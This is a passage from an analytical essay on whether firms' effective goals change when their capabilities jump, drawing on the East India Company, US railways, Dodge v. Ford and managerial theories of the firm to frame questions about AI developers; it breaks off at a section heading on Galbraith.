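# What powerful firms want, and whether new technology changes it: from chartered companies to AI developers

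## What it means to say that a company wants something

Companies make and sell things for money. Those that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also seek compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and influence over governments, customers and the rest of their industry. People have long disagreed about where such goals come from. One view is that they come from founders and executives, and that different people would have led the same company to pursue different goals. Another is that they come from the conditions those people work under: who owns the company, what the law requires of it, who finances it, who competes with it and what tools it uses. The dispute applies as much to the chartered trading companies of the seventeenth century as to the AI companies of 2026, and it matters most when a firm's abilities suddenly grow.

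Suppose a company that sells access to AI models trains one far more capable than any it has had. It could expand its existing business faster, with more products, more customers and bigger data centres. Or it could start doing something else, such as keeping the model to itself, taking up research that no customer has asked for, or trying to shape how a government uses the technology. To predict which, an outsider has to know what the company already wanted, and the company's own account is weak evidence of that.

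### Stated and effective goals

A company's stated goal is the purpose written in its charter, mission statement or prospectus. Its effective goal is the one its choices consistently serve when its aims conflict. Writers on management make nearly the same distinction between "official" and "operative" goals. Official goals appear in charters, annual reports and public statements, and *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, describes them as usually ambiguous because they aim at acceptance. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of a well-known 1975 management article, explains that the ambiguity hides what an operative goal specifies, namely where the money will come from and which other goals will go without it. Kerr's example of an official goal is "All Americans are entitled to health care", which hardly anyone objects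 to until they hear how much it would cost.

The evidence for a company's effective goal is therefore what it gives up. If the safest product is also the best-selling one, releasing it doesn't show whether the company cares more about safety or sales. If the safest product sells badly, the company has to give up some safety or some sales, and a run of such decisions begins to show a pattern. But a firm that turns down a lucrative contract, citing principle, may be sacrificing profit, or it may be building a reputation that will attract better staff and richer customers next year. One refusal isn't enough to tell which. The evidence is stronger when the sacrifice is large, when the firm is unlikely to recoup it, and when the firm makes the same choice in different circumstances.

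### How a group can hold a position that none of its members holds

The word "wants" still needs some defence, since a company has no mind apart from the minds of the people in it. Philosophers who write about group agency reply that a group can arrive at a position which every one of its members rejects. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows how with a company that its employees own. Three of them must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to accept the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable, and their opinions are these:

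| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Accept the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote directly on the sacrifice, they reject it unanimously. If a chairperson instead takes a show of hands on each of the three conditions and derives the decision from the results, the company accepts it, because every condition has two votes out of three. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, and only the procedure differs. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma: a group can follow its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its positions consistent and sometimes overrule its members, possibly all of them. Groups that act over time can hardly avoid this choice, because old decisions affect new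 ones. A board that votes one year to build a data centre, and the next to promise lenders a fixed return, has largely settled what it must charge customers in the third, whatever the directors would by then prefer. For such reasons, List (2021), who developed the theory with Pettit, counts corporations, courts and states among the groups that can function as goal-directed agents.

Critics answer that members can foresee the result and vote strategically. Employee A, who thinks the measure useless, can block the pay sacrifice by denying that the danger is serious, since that condition then fails by two votes to one. On this view, the apparent group mind is just three people manoeuvring around a voting rule. This is a fair objection to the claim that groups are agents in their own right. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that nobody can predict what a company will do from its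 members' opinions alone, because the manoeuvring also depends on the rule. The idea of an effective goal requires only the modest claim. *Institutions, functions, purposes* (2008), an essay on social institutions, cautions that organisations have no "essences" and no inherent functions. An effective goal requires neither, because it is a pattern in the decisions people make under certain rules, and it can change when the people or the rules do.

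### Material and social technologies

A voting rule is a way of organising people to get something done, and some economists regard such arrangements as a kind of technology. Nelson and Sampat (2001), in *Making sense of institutions as a factor shaping economic performance*, describe institutions as standard "social technologies" and economic growth as the joint evolution of social and "physical" technologies. Nelson, in *What Makes an Economy Productive and Progressive?*, explains the difference with a recipe. The recipe, with its ingredients and equipment, is physical technology, while the way several people divide and coordinate the work is social technology. Other examples are hybrid corn seed, a physical technology, and the multidivisional company, a social technology in which each division is responsible for a few products or markets and top management monitors the divisions. "Material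 technology" is a less misleading name than "physical technology", since the category includes technical methods and AI models as well as machines.

Each kind can change the other. In the late nineteenth century, a new technique changed both how the firms that used it were organised and the law they worked under. A breakthrough in organic chemistry had given university-trained chemists a special ability to develop synthetic dyes. In Nelson's account, German firms had to develop the industrial research laboratory to use these chemists' skills. Germany tightened its patent law, and new law settled who held the patents on a hired scientist's discoveries. German governments also paid universities to train more chemists.

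Nelson, in *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution*, argues that social technologies advance more slowly than physical ones because people can seldom test them cleanly. Experiment stations could grow hybrid corn in trial plots and show farmers the results, but nobody can run the same company with and without divisions, and "divisions" meant different things in different companies. The argument rests on four cases, and Nelson concedes that progress in the two kinds cannot be compared directly, so it is better treated as a plausible generalisation than as a finding. If it is right, a far more capable AI would at first arrive in companies whose ownership, law and finance nobody had yet redesigned for it, and those companies would probably begin by pursuing the same things as before, but faster.

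AI might disturb the structures more directly than a new dye or a better seed would, because the structures themselves process information. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes markets and bureaucracies this way. A price condenses the circumstances of many buyers and sellers into one number, and a government statistic does something similar for a population. These summaries let people act together without understanding the whole, but people can overlook what the summaries leave out. A market price may omit the harm from carbon emissions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to growing instability in the housing market. Inside a firm, a quarterly profit figure plausibly leads managers to attend to what it counts and neglect the rest.

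Farrell and colleagues group large AI models with markets and bureaucracies rather than with steam and electricity. They also deny that the models are intelligent agents. That judgement was about the systems of early 2025 and holds up poorly now that companies run models as agents, but their account of markets does not depend on it. If the account is correct, an AI model is a material technology that can take over some of the work of a social one. A company that bought models to do its middle managers' work would also be changing its own structure.

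### The argument and its weak points

With these terms the argument that structures govern what firms pursue, applied to AI companies, runs as follows.

1. The structures a firm lives in (ownership, law, finance, competition and the tools of production) reward certain pursuits, and firms come to follow the rewards.
2. Present structures reward AI companies for pursuing money, compute and influence.
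3. New technology can alter the structures as well as the tools.
4. So what a company does with a far more capable AI depends on which structures survive its arrival.

"Reward" in the first premise is shorthand for what owners, lenders, customers and courts do. Kerr collected cases in which such rewards influenced behavior more than intentions did. One insurer's claims division hoped for good work but got good attendance. It gave outstanding staff a rise of 5 percent, ordinary staff 4 percent and grossly negligent staff 3 percent, but anyone due a 4 or 5 percent rise lost all of it if they were absent or late three times in six months. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the courts earned $325 if they found the person incapacitated and $125 if they did not, and 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity.

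The Florida figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only clear cases may have reached a hearing and Kerr offers no county with equal fees for comparison. All of these examples also concern rewards to individuals, so applying them to whole firms assumes that investors and competitors influence a company roughly as a pay scheme influences a clerk.

The argument depends on how strongly one reads its first premise. Almost nobody denies that structures influence firms, and Kerr allows that some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees conscientious without any reward for it. But influence alone is not enough to support the conclusion, because if executives keep real freedom to choose, the use of a more capable AI depends on them as well as on the surviving structures.

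The second premise is a factual claim about particular companies at a particular time. It could be true of money but false of influence, for example if founders sought influence when nobody rewarded them for it.

The dye industry supports the third premise, and an older proposal describes how technology might change goals. In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), the sociologist Charles Perrow linked an organisation's technology and stage of growth to its major tasks: raising capital, winning legitimacy, finding skills and coordinating the work. He argued that these tasks predict who holds power, and that the power structure limits the range of operative goals. His main example was the general hospital, though he also discussed profit-making organisations. On this account, a new technology changes goals by changing who is in charge, but it sets only the range of goals,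 and someone still chooses within that range.

### Three views and what would count against them

The structural view holds that ownership, law, finance and competition determine a firm's effective goal. On this view, the goal need not be profit, and economists from the 1930s to the 1960s described structures that left managers free to pursue growth. It would weaken the view if two firms with the same legal form, similar investors and the same rivals kept making opposite choices, at real cost to themselves, for as long as different people ran them.

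On the leadership view, founders and executives determine a company's goal. One way to test this is to look at what happens when a chief executive is replaced. If the successor had quite different convictions but the company's costly choices stayed the same, that would be evidence against the view. It would be stronger evidence if those choices then changed when the company changed owners. The test is imperfect because boards tend to pick successors who suit them, and a former leader's convictions may persist in the rules that leader wrote.

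On the convergence view, both of these matter less, because almost any ambitious goal leads a firm to seek money, compute and influence, which help with nearly everything. AI theorists have made the same argument about machines, and call such aims instrumental goals. A firm trying to cure diseases and a firm trying to enrich its shareholders would then buy the same chips and lobby the same ministers. An ambitious organisation that repeatedly passed up money, compute or influence it could have had on easy terms, and still pursued its aim, would count against this view.

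The structural and convergence views are hard to tell apart at a listed company, because both predict that it will pursue money. They are easier to distinguish at an organisation without shareholders. If a charity developing AI pursued compute as hard as its commercial rivals did, that would favour the convergence view, though competition for staff and customers might also push the charity to do so. How a firm spends its money is another test. On the convergence view, money is a means to other goals, so the firm should spend it readily on them.

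### Changes that look alike from outside

Suppose the company with the new model stops selling access to its best system and uses it only internally. The company's goal may have changed, or it may have found a new way to pursue the same goal. In the second case, it still wants profit but expects to earn more by designing drugs or software with the model than by selling access to it. We would then expect it to go back to selling access once that became more profitable.

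The sign of a new goal is that a company reverses its priorities under similar conditions. For example, it might once have put profit ahead of a lead in research whenever the two conflicted, and now do the reverse with no more money to spare than before. Similar conditions are hard to find just after a large jump in the company's ability.

The remaining possibility is that the company had the goal all along and is now free of a constraint. A constraint is a condition a firm must meet to keep operating, such as a minimum profit or a legal duty, whether or not the firm cares about it. The company may have always preferred research to sales and sold access only to pay for compute. Once the new model cuts its costs or attracts patient investors, the company can stop selling access. In that case, the preference should be visible in what the company did earlier whenever it had slack, meaning resources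 beyond what it needed to satisfy those it depended on.

The last case makes it hard to infer a firm's goals from its choices. While money is tight, a firm that must make a profit behaves much like a firm that wants to make one. The difference shows only after they have met the minimum, when the first spends the surplus on something else and the second keeps accumulating. A founder's claim that profit only serves to fund the mission is therefore hard to check until the company has money to spare.

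## Chartered companies, railways and the first giant firms, 1600 to 1919

The English East India Company, a body of London merchants and investors, suddenly became much richer in 1765, when it gained the right to tax tens of millions of people. Its record is a fair test of whether a firm keeps its goals when its abilities jump. US railways and car makers provide another test, because their new abilities came from machines and changed who ran the firms.

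### A trading company acquires a tax base

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Investors pooled their money in a joint stock and divided the profits. The Company's agents bought spices, and later cotton cloth, silk, indigo, saltpetre and tea, and paid for them mostly in silver. Later charters let the Company raise troops, make war and govern its settlements, and in 1668 Charles II granted it Bombay for £10 a year. The Company needed the state's permission for all of this, and the Crown, and later Parliament, could refuse to renew its monopoly. The state was therefore its most important supplier in terms of resource dependence, the power that suppliers of money, labour or permission have over an organisation.

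Each of the Company's three regional headquarters, in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, kept its own army. According to the National Army Museum, these forces were only a few guards at trading posts until the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. Most of the soldiers were Indian infantry under European officers. In 1767 the Company had 15,490 Indian infantry and 2,502 Europeans on the Coromandel coast. European training and weapons gave small forces a large advantage, and at Buxar in 1764 about 7,000 Company troops beat an army of nearly 40,000.

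After Buxar, the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, had to come to terms with the Company. In August 1765 he granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect revenue, in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Until 1757 the Company's tax income in Bengal had come only from Calcutta and a few nearby villages. Robert Clive, who negotiated the grant, told the directors to expect a net gain of about £1.65 million a year. Accounts that a House of Commons committee published in 1773 showed smaller surpluses. Net revenue reached £2.5 million in 1766–67 and left £1.25 million after civil and military spending. By 1770–71 revenue had fallen to £2.0 million and spending had risen to £1.7 million, leaving a surplus of about £275,000.

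### Profit by new means, or a new goal of rule

The Company seems to have used much of the money to carry on its old business on better terms. It bought Bengal's goods with Bengal's taxes, so it needed far less silver. Its shipments of bullion to India averaged about £586,000 a year in the quarter-century to 1760 and about £150,000 a year over the next twelve years. Some of that fall came before the grant, because Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757 had already brought in a great deal of Indian money. The shareholders raised the dividend from 6 to 10 percent in 1766 and voted for 12.5 percent the next year, but Parliament stopped them.

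The armies are the best evidence that the Company had acquired a new goal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Indian Army*, the Company had 6,680 men in Bengal, 9,000 in Madras and 2,550 in Bombay in 1763. By 1805 it had 64,000 each in Bengal and Madras, and 26,500 in Bombay. The total had risen from about 18,000 to more than 150,000, far more soldiers than the Company needed to buy cloth. A good part of the growth also came when expansion was no longer profitable. The wars of Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, added heavily to the Company's debts, and the directors protested.

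But an army can grow without anyone in London wanting an empire. Land taxes pay for soldiers, and more land needs more soldiers. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*, the grant of 1765 gave the Company vast resources to fund an army for further expansion. The South African Military History Society describes how subsidiary alliances let the Company maintain more and more troops at its allies' expense. When an ally fell behind with the payments, the Company could take territory instead. The Company might have made each conquest to stay solvent and still ended up governing a subcontinent.

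The Company's greatest gain, the grant of 1765, began in large part as a defence of its employees' private trade, from which the shareholders earned nothing. The Company's pay system was an example of the badly designed rewards that Kerr collected. It paid its officials, whom it called servants, small salaries and let them trade within Asia on their own account. In Bengal they used the *dastak*, a pass that exempted the Company's goods from inland duties, to cover their private cargoes, while local merchants paid as much as 40 percent. The nawab, or ruler, of Bengal, Mir Qasim, protested and then abolished the duties for everyone, which ended the officials' advantage. They went to war with him in 1763, and that war led to Buxar and the grant.

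Parliament then tightened its control over the Company. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed between one and ten million people, and by 1772 the Company could not meet its debts in London. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and capped its dividend at 6 percent until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of that year created a governor-general and council in Calcutta, barred the most senior officials from private trade, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence on revenue and war. Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further, giving a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, power over the Company's government, wars and revenue, while leaving trade and appointments to the directors. The Act also declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation".

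That declaration stopped very little, as the troop numbers for 1805 show. A letter to Calcutta could take half a year, so a governor-general could fight a war before anyone in London could respond. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on Indian trade in 1813 and all its remaining commerce in 1833. In its last decades of rule in India, the Company no longer traded but still paid its shareholders 10.5 percent a year out of Indian taxes.

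The shareholders' goal seems to have survived all of this, but they had less say over the expensive decisions, which passed to soldiers, governors and ministers with aims of their own. Perrow's account, in which new tasks bring new people to power and those people choose among a limited range of goals, fits the case better than either an unchanging pursuit of profit or a sudden desire for empire. But the case does not fit easily with a simple version of the structural view, because the law of 1784 condemned conquest and the men on the spot went ahead with it anyway.

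### Railways and the salaried manager

In the United States, a new technology brought new people to power without conquest. Alfred Chandler, a business historian, described this change in *The Visible Hand* (1977). He argued that managers inside large firms had replaced the market, Adam Smith's "invisible hand", in coordinating production and distribution in much of the economy.

*Chandler's Explanation of the Development of the Modern Business Organization* summarises Chandler's view that while wood, wind, water and animals supplied the power, an owner with one or two managers could easily supervise a day's output. According to American Heritage, Chandler found no middle managers in the United States as late as 1840, meaning managers who both supervised other managers and reported to someone above them. Railways needed more managers because trains ran in both directions on a single track,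 over distances no owner could watch, and mistakes killed people. In October 1841 two trains of the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The company responded by splitting the line into divisions, each with a manager answerable for it, and placing a headquarters above them.

In 1855 Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the Erie Railroad, tried to explain why short railways made profits while long ones lost money. He wrote that the superintendent of a fifty-mile line could know the employees and attend to the details in person, but that this was impossible on a line of five hundred miles. His remedy was a hierarchy with exact duties at each level and frequent telegraph reports to superiors. The reports helped managers keep trains apart and see which parts of the business made money.

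Railways cost more than a family or a few partners could raise, so they sold shares and bonds to many investors. According to FutureBlind's *Book Notes*, the owners lacked the influence, knowledge, experience and commitment to take part in top decisions. Managers, meanwhile, were becoming professionals who trained for a long time and could lose their whole careers if the firm failed. Chandler concluded that career managers preferred policies that favoured the firm's long-term stability and growth to policies that maximised current profit. Economists later built formal models of managers like these.

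Chandler relied heavily on railway managers' responses to competition from the 1870s on as evidence of their motives. They first formed cartels to keep rates up. When the cartels broke down, they built and bought lines until each big company had its own routes to the main cities, often well ahead of the traffic. In the depression of the 1890s, companies with roughly a quarter of the country's mileage went bankrupt. This expansion suggests that managers wanted growth for its own sake, but there are other possible explanations. Chandler attributed much of it to Jay Gould, a financier with no career to protect in any one railway, whose raids on rival companies' connections pushed cautious managers into building. A railway also has to meet heavy costs whether or not its trains run, so a manager who cared only about profit, but over twenty years instead of one, might have given up the same dividends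 to keep the line busy.

Historians have argued more about Chandler's explanation of why big firms won. As Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin restate it, large integrated firms were much more efficient than the small family firms before them because salaried managers coordinated supply and sales better than markets did. A main objection is that late in the twentieth century many of these large firms lost ground to smaller, specialised companies that dealt with one another through long-term relationships rather than through a hierarchy or an anonymous market. If hierarchy was the most efficient arrangement only for a time, efficiency cannot explain why firms kept it afterwards. Chandler gave another explanation in the same book, perhaps without meaning to weaken the first. He wrote that a hierarchy that works well tends to keep itself in place and continue growing.

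### Veblen on making goods and making money

Thorstein Veblen, an economist who watched these firms grow, had already drawn a harsher conclusion in *The Theory of Business Enterprise* (1904). He separated industry, the making of goods, from business, the making of profits. In his account, engineers ran the machines and wanted precision, standard parts and an uninterrupted flow, while the businessmen who controlled the machines sought to profit by buying and selling. The businessmen most feared unrestricted production, because it would lower prices and wipe out most of their profit. So they held output back, combined with their rivals and spent money on advertising. Veblen wrote that they paid their salesmen "because it brings a gain to the employers", whether or not the work benefited the community.

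Chandler describes managers who want full trains, while Veblen describes businessmen who want the factory idle some of the time. Both could exist, in different markets. A firm with close rivals gains customers by running at full capacity and low cost, while restricting output is profitable only for a firm or cartel big enough to affect the price. Veblen argued from broad observation, so his account does not establish how common such restriction was. But if the distinction is sound, machines alone do not determine what a firm pursues, because a firm can use the same plant for either policy.

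### Henry Ford's surplus

Henry Ford looked like Veblen's engineer in charge of a business. The Ford Motor Company introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, which made it very profitable. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the company sold 472,350 cars in the year to July 1916 and made about $60 million, on a capital stock of $2 million. It held more than $52 million in cash. Over the years it had cut the price of its car from more than $900 to $440.

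Ford, who owned 58 percent of the shares, now wanted to cut the price to $360, nearly duplicate the main factory and build a smelter on the River Rouge. Shareholders would still receive their regular $1.2 million a year, but for the present the company would pay no more of the special dividends that had brought them $41 million since 1911. Ford told a newspaper that his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible.

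John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company and had begun making cars themselves, sued in November 1916. They asked the court to stop the expansion and make the company pay out at least three quarters of its cash surplus to shareholders. Ford's testimony helped their case considerably. He said the company's purpose was "to do as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned", and agreed that it would make money "incidentally". He added that if you did all that, the money would fall into your hands. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, bases his interpretation of the testimony on that last remark and sees Ford as a capitalist with a sound plan to earn more by selling more.

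The trial court ordered a dividend of more than $19 million and forbade the expansion. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend but allowed the expansion, reasoning that "the judges are not business experts". It did examine the company's finances when ruling on the dividend. The company could have sold more than 600,000 cars at the old price, so the price cut gave up at least $48 million. Even if it had paid for all the planned building at once, it would have had nearly $30 million left in cash and bonds. The court held that directors may choose how to make a profit but may not give up profit for some other end, because such a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

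The court's opinion suggests that Ford put expansion ahead of cheaper cars and cheaper cars ahead of payments to shareholders, a ranking that the legal argument tends to pass over. The company had cut its price almost every year, but in August 1915 it kept the price up to save for the new plant. A year later it could afford both the plant and a lower price, and it gave up special dividends to have them. Two decisions are limited evidence, but Ford's defence supports this ranking. He told the court that he had always favoured large cash balances and had often given way to other directors on dividends against his better judgement. The policy of low prices and rising output was also eight or ten years old by then, older than the assembly line, so the new technology probably removed a constraint on a goal Ford already had. John Dodge's departure from the board in 1913 may have removed another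 constraint.

In *Dodge v. Ford*, Roe (2021) argues that the company's goal was monopoly profit. Ford had 96 percent of the market for popular cars and needed to avoid labour unrest to keep it. In January 1914, when the Wobblies, a radical union, were trying to organise its workers, the company raised its basic wage to $5 a day, at a cost of about $10 million a year. Roe thinks Henry Ford talked about doing good because he could hardly tell a court that he was buying off labour to protect a monopoly. Roe also calculates that if the company had kept paying out two thirds of its profits, as it did in 1915, its cash would have fallen to about $300,000 in 1917, other things equal.

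This is a strong reply to an older theory that Ford withheld dividends to make the Dodges sell their shares cheaply. Ford eventually bought them out for $25 million, only $10 million less than they had first asked, and building River Rouge would have been a very expensive way to get that discount. Roe is less convincing on Ford's motive, because a man who wanted growth for its own sake would also have built River Rouge.

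### How far the ruling binds

Lawyers disagree about whether the Michigan court's sentence on corporate purpose is law. Stout (2008), in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford*, largely blamed this one opinion for the belief that corporations exist only to enrich shareholders. Stout regarded the sentence as dictum, a remark that the court did not need for its decision and that later courts may ignore. Stephen Bainbridge replied in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the court did need it. To order a dividend, the judges had to find that the directors had abused their discretion, and they did so by deciding that Ford was running the company mainly for the benefit of people other than its shareholders.

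Rhee agrees with Stout. The court could have decided the case solely by finding that a controlling owner had treated minority shareholders unfairly. Three of the eight judges voted for the dividend but declined to agree with "all that is said" about it in the main opinion. They did not explain why, but Rhee plausibly infers that they disliked the passage about the corporation's purpose. Later judges also made little use of that passage. Rhee counts 70 judicial opinions that cited the case between 1919 and 2019, compared with 1,145 citations in law reviews. Of the 70 opinions, 8 cited it for the idea of shareholder primacy. The Michigan Supreme Court quoted the sentence in 2022 and interpreted it as a duty that directors owe "first and foremost" to shareholders, which Rhee regards as a much weaker claim.

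Michigan's law matters less than that of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Bainbridge argues that Delaware's courts are, if anything, stricter than Michigan's, and Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, says that the state's supreme court settled the question in the stockholders' favour long ago. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024), directors may by default consider other people's interests only if doing so is rationally connected to long-term profit, and a board that is auctioning the company must consider only shareholders' interests. The post adds that a firm can opt out of these rules and adopt different duties. The judge's remarks behind this account were also dicta, so their authority is uncertain.

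Even on the strict reading, courts seldom enforce the duty in a firm's daily operations. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted on proper information and in good faith, and Rhee knows of no case in which a court held such directors liable merely because their operating decisions failed to maximise profit. A board that wants to cut car prices or raise wages need only say that doing so will increase profits in the long run. Ford could have said this, probably sincerely, and Roe thinks the judges would have been receptive. The duty constrains directors most when they openly declare another purpose, and otherwise leaves them considerable freedom.

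## Managers, growth and the argument from competition, 1932 to the 1960s

Henry Ford owned 58 percent of his company when he put a new factory ahead of dividends. By the end of the 1920s, many of the largest American companies had no known shareholder with more than 5 percent, and salaried managers of the kind Chandler described ran them. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, drew attention to this in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). If the people who run a company own almost none of it, they may not run it for profit. Over the next 35 years, economists proposed several other goals that managers might have. Others replied that managers' goals hardly matter, because competition removes any firm that does not maximise profit.

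### Control without ownership

Means (1931) had already published the groundwork for the book in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He defined control as the power to choose most of a company's directors, and tried to find out who had that power in the 200 largest American railways, utilities and industrial companies.

| Who had ultimate control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
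|---|---|---|
| Managers | 44% | 58% |
| People using a legal device, such as non-voting shares | 21% | 22% |
| A large minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| A small group owning nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | Negligible |

At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder had 0.34 percent of the shares, the twenty largest together had 2.7 percent, and no director had even 0.1 percent. Few shareholders of such a company went to its annual meeting. Most of those who voted signed a proxy giving their votes to a committee the managers had appointed. The managers could therefore pick the directors who were supposed to supervise them. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals who choose his successor.

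Legal devices could separate control from ownership almost as completely. In 1925 the car company that the Dodge brothers had founded issued shares, most of which carried no vote. The bank Dillon, Read then controlled the $130 million company with an investment of less than $2.25 million.

Means admitted that many of these classifications were careful guesses. He had reasonably reliable information on about two thirds of the companies, and he counted a company as management-controlled if its dominant shareholder was another company whose own managers were in control. Managers were also less secure than the table suggests. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana, set out to remove its chairman. The chairman, backed by the whole board, refused to go. Rockefeller, who had money and a name that few other shareholders had, wrote to the other shareholders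 and won with 59 percent of all the votes.

Berle and Means used arithmetic to show why control without ownership matters. Suppose the people in control own 60 percent of the shares and sell the company a property for $1 million more than it is worth. They lose $600,000 as shareholders and gain $1 million as sellers, so they come out $400,000 ahead. If they own 1 percent, they lose only $10,000 as shareholders on the same deal. The smaller their stake, the less their own profit depends on the company's.

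The book contains two apparently contradictory views of whom managers should serve, according to Bratton's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*. Most of the legal argument treats managers as trustees who should use their powers for the shareholders' benefit. But in the closing pages Berle and Means hoped that managers might become a "purely neutral technocracy" that divided the company's income among shareholders, workers and the public. Both views concern what managers should do. In the 1950s economists took up the separate question of what managers would do if nobody stopped them.

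### Baumol's sales maximiser

William Baumol, an economist who also advised companies, argued in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that the managers of large firms try to maximise sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to pay acceptable dividends and raise new capital. Executives' salaries seemed to depend more on a firm's size than on its profit, and banks, distributors and good employees all preferred a growing firm to a shrinking one.

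A small example shows how maximising sales revenue differs from maximising profit. If a firm makes Q units, it can sell them at a price of P = 100 − Q, and making them costs 20Q + 200. Its revenue is 100Q − Q², and its profit is 80Q − Q² − 200. Profit is highest at 40 units, where one more unit would bring in no more than the 20 it costs to make. Revenue keeps rising until 50 units, but profit there is only 1,300. If the shareholders insist on a profit of 1,350, a sales maximiser makes the largest output that still earns it. Solving 80Q − Q² − 200 = 1,350 gives Q = 40 + √50, or about 47.

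If a new technique cuts the cost of each unit from 20 to 10, the profit maximiser expands to 45 units. The sales maximiser can go all the way to 50, because it earns 1,800 there, well above the minimum.

| Unit cost | What the firm maximises | Output | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Profit | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| 20 | Sales, with a minimum profit of 1,350 | 47 | 53 | 2,491 | 1,350 |
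| 10 | Profit | 45 | 55 | 2,475 | 1,825 |
| 10 | Sales, with a minimum profit of 1,350 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,800 |

The second firm, the sales maximiser, still wanted the same thing, but the better technique freed it from a constraint. An outsider would have trouble seeing this from output alone, since the gap between the two firms shrinks from seven units to five. The firm's response to a change in the shareholders' minimum would show it more clearly, because that minimum used to limit its output and no longer does. If the shareholders raised the minimum from 1,350 to 1,390, the firm would have to cut output to about 43 with the old technique but would change nothing with the new one.

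A rise in overheads has the opposite effect. If the fixed cost rises from 200 to 250 and the unit cost stays at 20, the profit maximiser still makes 40 units, because a fixed cost doesn't change which output is most profitable. Its profit is now exactly 1,350. The sales maximiser needs a profit of 1,350, which only 40 units will yield, so it makes 40 units as well. This suggests a test, since only the sales maximiser cuts output and raises its price when overheads rise. Baumol thought that real firms did raise prices then, and counted it in the theory's favour. The evidence is weak, because a firm that adds a customary margin to its average cost would do the same.

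Baumol expected firms to be free of the minimum-profit constraint only rarely. Extra output eventually reduces revenue, but he assumed that extra advertising always raises it. A sales maximiser with 450 of profit above the minimum would therefore buy more advertising until its profit fell to the minimum. A better technology leaves a firm with money it has no use for only if nothing else it could buy would serve its goal.

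### Cyert and March: goals as bargains

Baumol's firm has one goal and one constraint, but Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how managers reach decisions, thought nobody decides once and for all which is which. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) they described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers, customers and others, each of whom stays only if the terms are good enough. The members bargain over those terms, some for money and others for commitments on policy, such as a bigger research budget or a promise to keep a plant open. The firm's goals result from these bargains. Budgets and precedents keep the goals fairly stable, because nobody has time to renegotiate everything each year.

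The bargains can conflict. Cyert and March listed five kinds of goal that guided a typical manufacturer's decisions on prices and output: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. The sales department wants a wide range of products in stock, while the production department wants long runs of a few. Firms cope by letting each department pursue its own target and by dealing with conflicts one at a time, as they become pressing. They also aim for results that are good enough, so they can often meet several targets that nobody could maximise together.

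A firm's aspiration level is the result it counts as good enough, and it changes with experience. In Cyert and March's formula, this year's target is a weighted average of last year's target, last year's result and the results of comparable firms. Suppose a company aimed to sell 100 units and sold 120, while comparable firms sold 110. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its new target is 60 + 24 + 22 = 106. The target rises by only 6 units, although the company beat the old one by 20.

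This lag produces slack. When results improve quickly, the members' demands take time to catch up, and the resources they have not yet claimed go to whoever is well placed to collect them. Shareholders may receive larger dividends than they would have insisted on, customers may pay less than the firm needed to charge to keep them, and executives may hire more staff than they need. Some slack also funds projects that a department has long wanted but could not have justified in a lean year. When results worsen, the firm can cut these extras without losing any members.

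Slack reveals the preferences of whoever gets the money, who may not be the people at the top. It also may not last long, as the East India Company's shareholders found when Parliament limited their dividend. If Cyert and March were right, the best time to learn what the groups inside a firm want is soon after a windfall, before outsiders have increased their demands.

The theory's weakness is that any decision can look like the result of some bargain, unless an observer knows beforehand who belongs to the coalition and how much each member can demand. Cyert and March dealt with this by writing detailed computer models of particular decisions. Their model of a department store's pricing predicted most of the prices to the penny. That is good evidence that the store's buyers followed simple rules, but it doesn't establish the goals of the store as a whole.

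### Galbraith's technical staff

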